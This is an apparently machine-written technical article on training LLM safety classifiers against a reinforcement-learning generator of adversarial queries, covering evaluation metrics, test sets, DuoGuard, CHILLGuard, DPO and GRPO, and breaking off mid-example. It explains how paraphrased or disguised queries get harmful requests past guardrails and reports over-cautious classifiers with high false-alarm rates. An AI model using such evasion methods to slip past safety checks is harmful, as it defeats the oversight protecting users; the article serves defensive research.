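# Training LLM safety classifiers against a generator of adversarial queries that learns by reinforcement

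## Safety classifiers, adversarial training and learned attackers

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that offer large language models (programs that write text one token, or word fragment, at a time) use these classifiers to block harmful requests before they reach the model and harmful answers before they reach the user. The classifier is separate from the language model it protects, so a developer can retrain or replace it without changing that model. People who want a harmful answer can reword their request until the classifier labels it safe. Developers can try to find such rewordings first by using reinforcement learning to train a second language model, the generator, to write queries that the classifier mislabels. They then retrain the classifier on those queries.

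### Where the classifier sits and why it is small

An input classifier reads the user's query before it reaches the language model, and an output classifier reads the model's answer, often together with the query. Anthropic uses both for its model Claude. According to *Exstill* (2026), this cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (queries worded to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Most systems give a fixed refusal when a classifier returns the label "unsafe". Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, tested a softer arrangement in which the system puts the classifier's warning before the query and passes both to the language model, which adds 2–10% to the total delay.

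Classifiers are small mainly to limit delay, because users wait for them to run on every request and every response. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production system, sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for nine calls in ten and reports a median of about 19 to 25 milliseconds. Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses a cascade. A probe, which is a classifier that reads the language model's internal activations and needs very little compute, scores every exchange, and only the suspicious ones go on to a separate small classifier. The cascade was more robust than the small classifier alone and reduced compute a hundredfold.

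It is unclear whether small classifiers are much less accurate. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a light classifier and a classifier that writes out its reasoning on the same data, and found that the reasoning did not improve accuracy. Na adds that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. This caution seems fair, because accuracy on familiar attacks is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

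### Missed harm, false alarms and the measures built on them

A safety classifier can err by labeling a harmful query safe (missed harm) or a harmless query unsafe (a false alarm). Classifiers differ a lot in the balance between these errors. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed about 4% of the harmful queries but raised false alarms on 43% of the harmless ones, while the open classifier WildGuard missed 11% and raised false alarms on 8%.

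Precision is the share of flagged queries that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful queries that the classifier flags. Either is easy to maximise at the expense of the other, as Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, showed with older detectors on real queries to a chatbot. Google's Perspective API had a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 2.7%; a model called HateBERT had a precision of 6.3% and a recall of 77.3%. Neither is much use. The F1 score combines the two measures so that a low value of either drags the total down:

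F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The two detectors score 5.3% and 11.6%.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of a safety classifier because harmful queries are rare. About 7% of the queries in ToxicChat are toxic, so a program that called every query safe would be right 93% of the time. Harm can be much rarer in production traffic. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled. Rarity also lowers precision. If one query in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful queries and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag 90 harmful and 999 harmless queries out of 100,000. Its precision is about 8%, meaning that only about 8% of the queries it flags are harmful.

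Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which a query counts as unsafe. Another limitation of F1 is that it measures performance only at that threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. AUPR is high when harmful queries rank above harmless ones, whatever their exact scores.

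The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. Take ten queries, four of them harmful, and a threshold of 0.5:

| Query | True label | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | unsafe | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C | unsafe | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| D | unsafe | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| E | safe | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| F | safe | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| G to J | safe | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | all below 0.25 |

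Before retraining, the classifier flags A, B, C and E, and its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. After retraining, it flags only A and B, so precision rises to 1, recall falls to 0.5 and F1 falls to 0.67. But the ranking is now perfect, because the four harmful queries have moved from ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8 to ranks 1 to 4. A common way to compute AUPR is to average the precision at the rank of each harmful query. By this method, AUPR rises from (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.81 to 1.

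The classifier would be flawless if an operator lowered the threshold to 0.35, but worse than before if the threshold stayed the same. A fall in F1 is therefore a loss for users until someone resets the threshold, and doing that well requires labelled data that resemble live traffic. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, found this pattern on ToxicChat when they retrained a classifier on generated queries.

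### Five common test sets

ToxicChat contains 10,166 queries that people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. Four other datasets are often used in this field, and each measures something different.

- WildGuard's test set, from Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, starts from 1,725 pairs of prompts and responses, both direct and adversarial, across 13 kinds of risk. Three people judged each pair, and they agreed only moderately on which prompts were harmful (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of a classifier's "errors" here are disputes about the label.
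- HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only. It contains nothing harmless. A classifier that flagged everything would get full marks, and AUPR is 1 by construction.
- The OpenAI Moderation set, which Markov and colleagues released, consists of web text and model-written text that they labelled under OpenAI's own categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.
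- XSTest, from Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Its makers wrote it for chat models, but it also serves to count a classifier's false alarms: *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for one recent classifier.

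HarmBench is also one source of attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that elicit the harmful behaviour from a chat model. For a classifier, the term means the percentage of harmful queries that it labels safe.

### Why fixed training data misses reworded attacks

A classifier learns whatever separates the two labels in its training data, which is often vocabulary or phrasing more than meaning. Röttger and colleagues attribute chat models' refusals of safe prompts to oversensitivity to particular words. Markov and colleagues similarly found that an early version of OpenAI's classifier labelled a bare mention of black women as hateful with high confidence. A model that relies on suspicious words flags innocent uses of them and misses harmful requests that avoid them.

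Lin and colleagues found that such learning transfers poorly. When they trained the same small model on six older toxicity datasets combined, it caught 37% of the toxic queries in ToxicChat and 5% of the jailbreaks. When they trained it on ToxicChat's training half, it caught 69% of the toxic queries and 84% of the jailbreaks.

Paraphrasing a text can change a classifier's verdict on it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model reword chatbot answers and ran both versions through six open classifiers. Of the answers that a classifier confidently scored as unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that the same classifier called safe. Fewer than 1% of the confidently safe answers changed verdict. The exact rates deserve little weight, since one fairly small model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, and the study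 reworded answers, not queries. But the asymmetry is worrying, because an attacker needs to get unsafe text classified as safe.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten classifiers on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Part of that drop is probably because nearly all the new prompts are harmful, while almost half of the public ones are harmless, and a permissive classifier gets those right easily. Even so, a classifier that catches only about a third of a new batch of attacks has not learned to recognize attacks in general.

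Adversarial training, the standard remedy, trains a model on correctly labeled inputs designed to make that model fail. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish a static form, which uses a fixed collection of attacks, from forms in which new attacks are created during training to target the current model. Once the model handles every attack in a fixed collection, the collection is no longer useful for finding its weaknesses. New attacks remain useful, but producing them takes a lot of work, which a generator can take over.

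Markov and colleagues at OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic examples meant to reduce their classifier's bias against named groups, and its average AUPR on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. They also tried adding a much larger volume of machine-written text, some of it labelled only by what they had asked the model to write, and this made the classifier worse. Adversarial training depends on the accuracy of such *intended labels*, meaning the labels that texts are supposed to have because of the instructions or examples they came from.

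### Two lines of descent

The idea of pitting a generator against a classifier comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell real data, such as photographs, from the generator's imitations, while the generator learns to produce imitations that the discriminator classifies as real. With images, the discriminator can supply a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make the picture look more real. Text does not allow such gradual changes because there are no words partway between one word and another.

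Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got round the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for what it does and not from correct examples. The vocabulary carries over to everything that follows. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action its probability; for a language model, an action is the next token, so the policy is the model itself. The *reward* is a number for the finished text. In SeqGAN, it is the probability the discriminator gives to the text being real. A *policy gradient* method samples some texts, looks at their rewards, and shifts the model's parameters so that highly rewarded texts become more likely. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, π for the policy and R(y) for the reward of text y, the expected reward J changes with θ as

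∇J(θ) = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

where E is the average over sampled texts. The formula needs only the value of the reward, never its gradient, so any scoring program will do as the opponent. In practice, most methods replace R(y) with an *advantage*, which is how much better a text scored than the average it is compared with.

SeqGAN alternates between updating the generator for some steps and retraining the discriminator on real texts and an equal number of fresh imitations. The loop for safety classifiers copies this alternation, but labeling is harder. In a GAN, everything the generator writes is fake by definition, so no one has to label it. A safety classifier has to separate safe queries from unsafe ones, and a generated query may be either, regardless of what the instruction asked for. The developer also wants to keep the classifier, whereas GAN users usually keep the generator.

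The other precursor is automated red teaming, in which one model searches for another's failures. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot of 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to judge whether the replies were offensive. Half a million questions from an untrained attacker drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. The attacker was then trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which penalizes it for drifting from the output of the model it started as. At the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the attacker's questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of those questions contained the same word. This is an early example of the loss of variety that also affects later attackers.

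### What the reinforcement learning trains

Several recent systems combine safety classifiers with reinforcement learning, but they use it in quite different ways. They often use the same algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each sample against others drawn for the same prompt.

Perez and colleagues trained an attacker against a chat model, using a fixed classifier as the judge. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) is a current example of such work, and trains both the attacker and the defending chat model with GRPO. Its attacks transfer to unseen models, though their diversity tends to collapse. These studies are good evidence about how learned attackers behave, but their results may not apply to safety classifiers, which fail by mislabeling text rather than by writing something harmful.

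Other developers apply reinforcement learning to the classifier itself. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that checks conversations against rules the user supplies, such as a ban on offering refunds. They first trained it on labelled examples, then used GRPO on 11,000 samples. In one comparison on a 4-billion-parameter model, training on labels alone gave an F1 of 53.2% on WildGuard, and a recipe that added written reasoning and GRPO gave 68.0%. Because the recipe added both at once, the contribution of reinforcement learning alone is unclear. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to agents, which are language models that act through software tools. For each case they sample eight verdicts and reward each one by how well its list of broken rules matches the reference list. A different 2026 classifier, also named *AdaGuard*,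 uses GRPO too. Huang and colleagues turned to GRPO because ordinary training had left their classifier over-cautious. Their early reward, based on matching keywords, gave high scores to outputs whose label contradicted their explanation, so they replaced it with a language model as judge. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) also uses GRPO to train a safety classifier.

None of these classifier-training stages uses a generator to search for the classifier's mistakes. They reward the classifier for agreeing with a reference answer, so it gets better at the cases its developers already have.

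Training a generator against a classifier is rarer. Ilin and colleagues at Apple reward their generator with the classifier's loss, which rises as the classifier assigns less probability to the intended label. The classifier is therefore the generator's opponent, the source of its reward and the model the developers want to improve.

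## How the generator and the classifier train each other

In each round of the loop, the developer takes queries with known labels, has the generator write variants of them, and scores the variants with the classifier. The developer then updates the generator to favour variants that the classifier gets wrong, chooses which variants to add to the training data, and retrains the classifier. The details differ a good deal between systems.

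*DuoGuard* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example because it describes each step closely. It trains a 0.5-billion-parameter classifier against an 8-billion-parameter generator in English, French, German and Spanish. The paper first appeared online in February 2025, and the conference AISTATS published it in May 2026 as *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*.

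### The seed and its variants

The loop starts from *seeds*, queries that already have a label. DuoGuard's seed data contain about 2.06 million examples from public datasets, of which 81.4% are in English, 8.9% in French, 5.2% in Spanish and 4.5% in German. To discourage the classifier from relying on keywords, Deng and colleagues removed from the seed data some of the harmful examples in which particular words dominate, and added harmless medical and legal questions that contain sensitive terms.

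Some seed labels may be wrong. In BeaverTails, one of the sources, each label applies to a question and an answer together, so the same question can have different labels. Deng and colleagues counted such a question as unsafe if any of its labels was "unsafe". A harmless question that once received a harmful answer could therefore be labeled unsafe in the seed data, and all its variants would get the same wrong label.

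The generator is an "uncensored" model, chosen because it will write harmful queries on request. If a seed is unsafe, the generator is told to write a new unsafe query in a given language, on the same subject and of similar tone and length. If the seed is safe, it is told to write a new safe query. It writes eight variants per seed, and a variant's true label can differ from its intended one.

Deng and colleagues filter the variants with the untuned version of the generator, which rates the harmfulness of each from 1 to 5. They keep variants of safe seeds that score 2 or less and variants of unsafe seeds that score 3 or more. They also discard refusals and any variant whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters.

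DuoGuard therefore looks for both unsafe queries that the classifier labels safe and safe queries that it labels unsafe. Generating only unsafe queries would put all the effort into finding missed harm, but the classifier could then lower its training loss just by learning to recognise the generator's style, much as a GAN's discriminator does. It would then raise false alarms on harmless queries written in a similar style. *DARWIN* (2026) presents a system that disguises both harmful and harmless queries, and gives nearly the same reason for doing so, which is to keep the classifier from learning to treat an elaborate format as a sign of malice.

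### Scoring the variants

The classifier then scores every variant. DuoGuard's classifier is a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a probability for each of 12 categories of harm instead of text. A safe query should get a low probability in all 12.

The reward for a variant v with intended label L is

R(v) = −log C(L | v)

where C(L | v) is the probability that the classifier gives to the intended label. If the classifier gives the intended label a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, at 0.1 it is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. So the reward grows fastest where the classifier is confidently wrong. Deng and colleagues write of the "correct" label, but in practice this means the label inherited from the seed, so a variant with a false label earns a high reward when the classifier gets it right.

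Confident errors are common. Deng and colleagues examined the mistakes that a classifier trained only on the seed data made on four French test sets. The harmful queries it missed mostly had scores near 0, and its false alarms mostly had scores near 1. A cheaper way to look for weaknesses would be to have humans label queries that the classifier scores near 0.5, but this would miss most of these errors. A loop that starts from an intended label can find them, provided the label is correct.

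Systems also differ in how long they search. DuoGuard always draws eight variants per seed. *DARWIN* keeps trying to disguise a query until the classifier gets one attempt wrong or it reaches a fixed maximum number of attempts. This saves computation when a disguise succeeds early and leaves more attempts for other queries. But it yields only one successful disguise per query, while DuoGuard may find several.

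### Updating the generator by direct preference optimisation

Deng and colleagues preferred direct preference optimisation (DPO) to online reinforcement learning, which would be the natural way to use the reward. They considered DPO more stable than PPO, a standard online method, and thought it needed less compute. With online reinforcement learning, the generator would learn from each small batch of variants before writing the next, perhaps hundreds of times before the developer retrained the classifier.

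DPO learns from pairs of texts, one preferred to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train language models on human preferences without first training a separate model to predict the reward. It starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is to maximise

E[R(v)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the generator being trained, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows in its derivation, this goal has an exact solution:

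π*(v) = π_ref(v) · exp(R(v)/β) / Z

The best generator takes the reference model's probability for each text and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is not practical to compute, because it sums over every possible text. Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the two models:

R(v) = β · log[π*(v) / π_ref(v)] + β · log Z

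The next ingredient is a standard model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that text v₁ is preferred to text v₂ at σ(R(v₁) − R(v₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two rewards appears, so the terms with Z cancel. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the two models' probabilities:

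loss = −log σ( β · log[π(v₁)/π_ref(v₁)] − β · log[π(v₂)/π_ref(v₂)] )

Lowering this loss makes the preferred text more likely, and the other text less likely, than they were under the reference model.

At the start of training, the generator and the reference model are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1. With β at 0.01, the value in DuoGuard, it falls only to 0.686, which leaves nearly as much to gain by moving further from the reference model, so a low β penalizes that movement only weakly. The loss for a single pair never reaches a minimum, since widening the gap between the two logarithms always lowers it a little more. The training schedule in DuoGuard, one pass through the pairs at a very low learning rate, probably limits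 the generator's drift more than the penalty does.

To build the pairs, Deng and colleagues apply two tests to each seed's variants: whether the classifier got the variant wrong, and whether the untuned generator's harmfulness rating matches the intended label. In each pair, the preferred variant passes both tests and the rejected one passes only one. The second test encourages the generator to write variants that fit their labels, which the reward formula alone does not.

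This procedure discards information that online reinforcement learning would use. It counts each variant only as a success or a failure, so the size of the reward is lost. An unsafe query that the classifier rates 49% likely to be unsafe counts the same as one it rates 1% likely. A seed also produces no pair on the classifier's errors if the classifier gets all eight variants right. If each variant independently has a 5% chance of success, this happens to about two thirds of the seeds (0.95⁸ = 0.66). The share rises as the classifier improves, so the generator has less to learn from as its task gets harder.

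The other difference is that DuoGuard's generator writes all its variants for a round before it learns from any of them. If an update makes it better at exploiting some weakness, it cannot try out the improvement until the next round, whereas an online method would do so immediately. The advantage of DPO is that it needs only one batch of generated text per round, and writing text with an 8-billion-parameter model takes much more compute than scoring it with a classifier a sixteenth of the size.

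Sources disagree on whether this is reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues describe DPO as offline reinforcement learning and say that reinforcement learning drives their system, while *Direct Preference Optimization* presents the method as training without reinforcement learning. The label matters little, but DuoGuard's results are weak evidence about generators trained online, which explore much more.

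### Choosing the training data and retraining the classifier

DuoGuard adds to its training data only the variants that the classifier got wrong. It keeps everything already there, so by the second round the classifier trains on the seed data plus the errors from both rounds. In symbols, with S for the training data and t for the round,

S(t) = S(t−1) + the misclassified variants of round t

*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DuoGuard's loop to a classifier of Chinese text. Unlike DuoGuard, it adds all the variants to the training data, including those the classifier already gets right, and in the second round it replaces the first round's variants with the new ones.

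Adding only the variants that the classifier gets wrong focuses training on its weaknesses, but it also concentrates false labels, because a good classifier will disagree with nearly every false label and each disagreement counts as an error. Adding every variant dilutes the false labels, but it makes the training set much larger and fills it mostly with easy queries. Keeping old variants protects against forgetting, because the classifier still sees earlier kinds of attack after the generator moves on to a new one. Replacing them keeps the training set from growing and gives the newest attacks more weight.

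CHILLGuard also scores its variants after the classifier has trained on them, whereas DuoGuard scores its variants with a classifier that has not. Yu and colleagues train the CHILLGuard classifier on the first round's variants, then use it to decide which of those variants count as errors when they build the generator's preference pairs. Any variant the classifier still misclassifies after this training is either very hard or wrongly labelled, and the generator learns to produce more of both.

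Both systems retrain the classifier in each round, starting again from the original pretrained language model. Deng and colleagues do this for stability, and Yu and colleagues do it to avoid overfitting through repeated training on the same data. *DARWIN* starts from an existing classifier, Qwen3Guard, and keeps updating it, creating new attacks for each small batch of training examples. These attacks target the classifier in its current state, whereas the errors that DuoGuard uses come from a classifier that the developer is about to replace. But continuous updating makes it harder to tell whether a change in the classifier's behaviour comes from the new data or from the order in which it was trained on that data.

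It is uncertain how many rounds are worthwhile. *FORK* (2026) alternates four updates of an attacker with four updates of a guardrail protecting a model that has tasks to complete. After the guardrail's second update, the average attack success rate was 64.2 percentage points lower than with no guardrail, and later updates brought no clear further gain. Each of the attacker's later updates still raised its success rate against the guardrail it faced at that point, by 1.6 to 4.7 points. These figures come from the 65 cases used in training, so they do not measure how well the guardrail would work on other cases.

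### DuoGuard's scores

In English, DuoGuard has an average F1 of 74.9 over six test sets, against 63.4 for Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, a model 16 times as large. DuoGuard is also faster, taking about 16 milliseconds per query against 59. Its F1 averages in the other three languages are between 72 and 74. Two of the test sets, RTP-LX and XSafety, are multilingual; Deng and colleagues translated the other four from English.

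The English average conceals large differences between test sets:

| Test set | DuoGuard (0.5B) | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Difference | Seed data include its training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | −6.1 | no |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | −8.2 | no |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | +16.1 | yes |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | +16.0 | yes |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | +43.2 | no |
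| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | +8.0 | no |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 | +11.5 | |

DuoGuard does worse than Llama Guard 3 on XSTest and OpenAI Moderation. It does much better on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, but its seed data include the training sets of both. Although Deng and colleagues removed any overlap with the test queries, a classifier still has an advantage on a test set when it has learned from queries from the same source, labelled by the same rules. Lin and colleagues found how large this advantage can be when they trained a small model on ToxicChat's training half.

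RTP-LX, a test of toxic language, accounts for more than half of DuoGuard's lead. Without it, the averages would be 71.6 and 66.4. Both classifiers work, so the 43-point gap on this test probably reflects different definitions of unsafe content more than different skill at detecting it. A five-point lead over a model 16 times DuoGuard's size is still a good result, but the comparison does not show that the loop produced the lead, because the two classifiers differ in all their training data.

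The same problem affects another of the paper's comparisons. Deng and colleagues used the finished dataset to train a classifier on Llama-3.2-1B, the base of the smallest Llama Guard 3. Their classifier's English average was 75.7, compared with 45.2 for that Llama Guard model. A larger version of their classifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 76.2. These results show that data chosen based on one small classifier's errors can train other classifiers well, but they do not separate the contribution of the generated queries from that of the two million seed examples.

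### Did the trained generator cause the improvement?

Only a comparison of DuoGuard's rounds gives evidence about the loop itself. The classifier trained on seed data alone is much better in English than in French, Spanish or German. After the first round, all three improve substantially, Spanish and German the most. By the second round, Spanish and German are level with French, and the gap to English is smaller. This convergence between languages is separate from the paper's theorem that an idealised version of the two models converges to an equilibrium.

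Deng and colleagues attribute the improvement to their synthetic data, which seems right. It is much less clear that the adversarial part was needed, because the first round also changed the mix of languages. English makes up 81% of the seed data but only 13% of the queries generated in that round, while German makes up 35%, French 27% and Spanish 24%. For a classifier that had been trained on little German, adding a lot of it would probably have helped even if nobody had selected the queries for difficulty.

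The paper's experiments with seed data support this suspicion. A classifier trained only on the English seeds had an F1 of 51.3 on the French translation of OpenAI Moderation. Adding the French seeds, which are public data, raised it to 65.2 and also raised the Spanish and German scores by 7.4 and 12.9 points. So more data in other languages can produce large gains without a generator.

The order of the steps gives a further reason for doubt. In the first round, the variants come from the generator as released, before it has had any feedback from the classifier. DPO updates the generator at the end of that round, so the classifier first receives queries from the trained generator in the second round. The large gains in the first round therefore did not come from training the generator.

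DuoGuard's loop shifts the new data towards languages the classifier handles less well, because it adds only variants the classifier gets wrong. This shift could be counted as a benefit of the loop, and it would be valuable where the developer did not know of the weakness. In this case the weakness was visible in the composition of the seed data, and a developer could have asked the generator for more German.

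Neither the paper nor its appendix includes the obvious control, which is to add the same number of ordinary synthetic queries, in the same mix of languages, without selecting them for the classifier's errors. A full test would compare four classifiers. The first would be trained on the seed data alone, and the other three on the seed data plus equal numbers of extra queries. The second would get a random sample of the untrained generator's variants, the third would get variants from that generator that the classifier got wrong, and the fourth would get errors found by the trained generator. Comparing each classifier with the one before it would show what extra data, selection and the generator's training each contribute.

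CHILLGuard comes closer to such a test. All its data are in Chinese, so the mix of languages cannot explain a difference. The generator writes four variants per seed in both rounds, and the second round's variants replace the first's, which keeps the training sets at about the same size. Yu and colleagues report these F1 scores on their own test set, for classifiers of three sizes:

| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
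|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data only | 63.80 | 79.89 | 78.87 |
| Seed data and variants from the untrained generator | 77.43 | 85.46 | 84.42 |
| Seed data and variants from a generator trained with DPO | 72.57 | 88.45 | 88.85 |
| Seed data and variants from a generator trained with a modified DPO | 82.72 | 89.43 | 89.77 |

The untrained generator gives gains of 5.6 to 13.6 points, but this comparison doesn't control for training set size, since four variants per seed make the set up to five times as large. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative. Training the generator with ordinary DPO added 3.0 points for the 4B classifier and 4.4 for the 8B one, but lowered the smallest classifier's score by 4.9 points. With the modified DPO, all three classifiers gained 4.0 to 5.4 points over the untrained generator.

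This is the best evidence here that training the generator helps, and it is suggestive, but I would not lean on the exact figures.

The modified DPO differs from ordinary DPO only in raising β for batches of pairs that the generator already separates well and lowering it for other batches. The adjustment depends on how a batch compares with the running average, so β should usually stay close to its starting value. Such a slight change seems unlikely to improve the smallest classifier by ten points and the larger two by only one. Chance variation between training runs is a likelier explanation, and if it can produce a ten-point difference for one classifier, it could also produce the three-to-five-point difference between a trained generator and an untrained one.

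The test set is also closely related to the training data. Only 1,184 of its 51,745 queries are original user queries, and Yu and colleagues produced the rest with the same rewriting and generation methods they used for the seed data. They report no such row-by-row comparison on outside test sets. Repeating the experiments in the second and third rows several times, and scoring the results on queries that people wrote, would be more informative than running further rounds of the loop.

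## Group relative policy optimisation of the generator

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the size of each reward and updates the generator after every batch of text, whereas DuoGuard's preference pairs record only whether the classifier got a variant wrong, and the generator learns from them once per round. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, a second model scored them, and the update made the above-average answers more likely. To train a generator this way, a developer replaces the question with a seed, the answers with variants of that seed, and the score with the classifier's loss.

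### The objective and its terms

For a seed x, the generator writes a group of G variants, v₁ to v_G. GRPO then maximises

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|vᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ) − β Kᵢₜ } ]

The index i runs over the variants and t over the tokens within a variant, and |vᵢ| is the length of variant i in tokens. The formula averages over the tokens of each variant and then over the group.

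Aᵢ is the advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in a variant gets the same advantage, because the classifier scores only the finished query. A single word may have caused the classifier's mistake, but the update credits all the words equally.

The probability ratio ρᵢₜ is the generator's current probability for a token divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the variant. Developers often take several update steps on one batch of text, and the ratio corrects for the text coming from a slightly outdated generator after the first step.

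Clipping limits how much the generator can gain from one batch. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, the clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8, and the formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products. Once a token in a successful variant has become 1.2 times as likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. Tava (2026) points out in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* that the ratio can still leave the interval, because clipping only removes the incentive to go further. Clipping also has no effect on the first step, when every ratio is 1, so it did nothing in the experiments of Shao and colleagues, who took only one step per batch.

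The last term is the KL penalty. GRPO estimates it token by token as

Kᵢₜ = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the generator and the reference model give to the token. The estimate is 0 when the two agree, 0.19 when the generator has doubled the token's probability and 0.31 when it has halved it. Differentiating shows how weak the penalty can be. It pulls a token's log-probability back with a force of β(1 − π_ref/π), which can never exceed β for a token that the generator has made more likely. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, while a successful variant's advantage is often above 1. The penalty therefore barely resists a strong advantage in any one update, although its effect can build up over many updates. Whether it prevents narrowing is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.

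Many developers who train models on mathematics leave out the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, justify this by noting that a rule-based check of the final answer stays accurate however far the model drifts. This justification does not apply to a generator, because its reward depends on the intended label, which may become less reliable as the text moves away from what the reference model would write.

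*DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version that resembles the loop between generator and classifier. After each round, the developer retrains the scoring model on the policy's new outputs, mixed with 10% of older data, and makes the current policy the new reference model. The penalty then measures only the drift since the last reset, so a generator can move a long way over several rounds while the penalty stays small.

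### What GRPO drops from PPO

GRPO takes the ratio and the clipping from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), but replaces the predictions of PPO's value model with the group's average reward. The value model is a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that predicts from an unfinished text the reward that the finished text will get. PPO's advantage measures how much better the text turned out than predicted.

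*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts three copies of the language model in memory for PPO (policy, reference model and value model) and two for GRPO. GRPO saves more memory than that count suggests, because PPO has to train the value model, and training a network takes several times as much memory as running it. With a generator the size of DuoGuard's, the value model would add another 8 billion parameters to train, while the classifier being attacked has half a billion.

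Shao and colleagues give a second reason for dropping the value model. When the reward arrives only at the end of a text, it is hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. In the loop, the value model would also go out of date whenever the developer retrained the classifier, whereas a group average always comes from the classifier's current scores.

### One group worked by hand

Suppose the generator writes four variants of a harmful seed, all meant to be unsafe. Each variant's reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to "unsafe". The four rewards have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 1.21.

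| Query | Probability of "unsafe" | Reward | Advantage | Chance of being written after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.71 | 20.2% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.67 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.33 | 22.2% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 3.00 | +1.71 | 37.1% |

The last column comes from a toy model in which these four queries are the only texts the generator can write. Each starts with a 25% chance, and the update is a single step of size 1 on the generator's logits, the scores that a language model turns into probabilities. Query 4 becomes much more likely, and the other three become less likely. In a real generator, the update changes the probabilities of tokens, so it also makes other texts that share words or structure with query 4 more likely, which is how the generator learns a type of attack from individual successes.

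The generator becomes less likely to produce query 3, even though the classifier was unsure about it. Query 3 scored well above queries 1 and 2, but query 4's score raised the average above all three.

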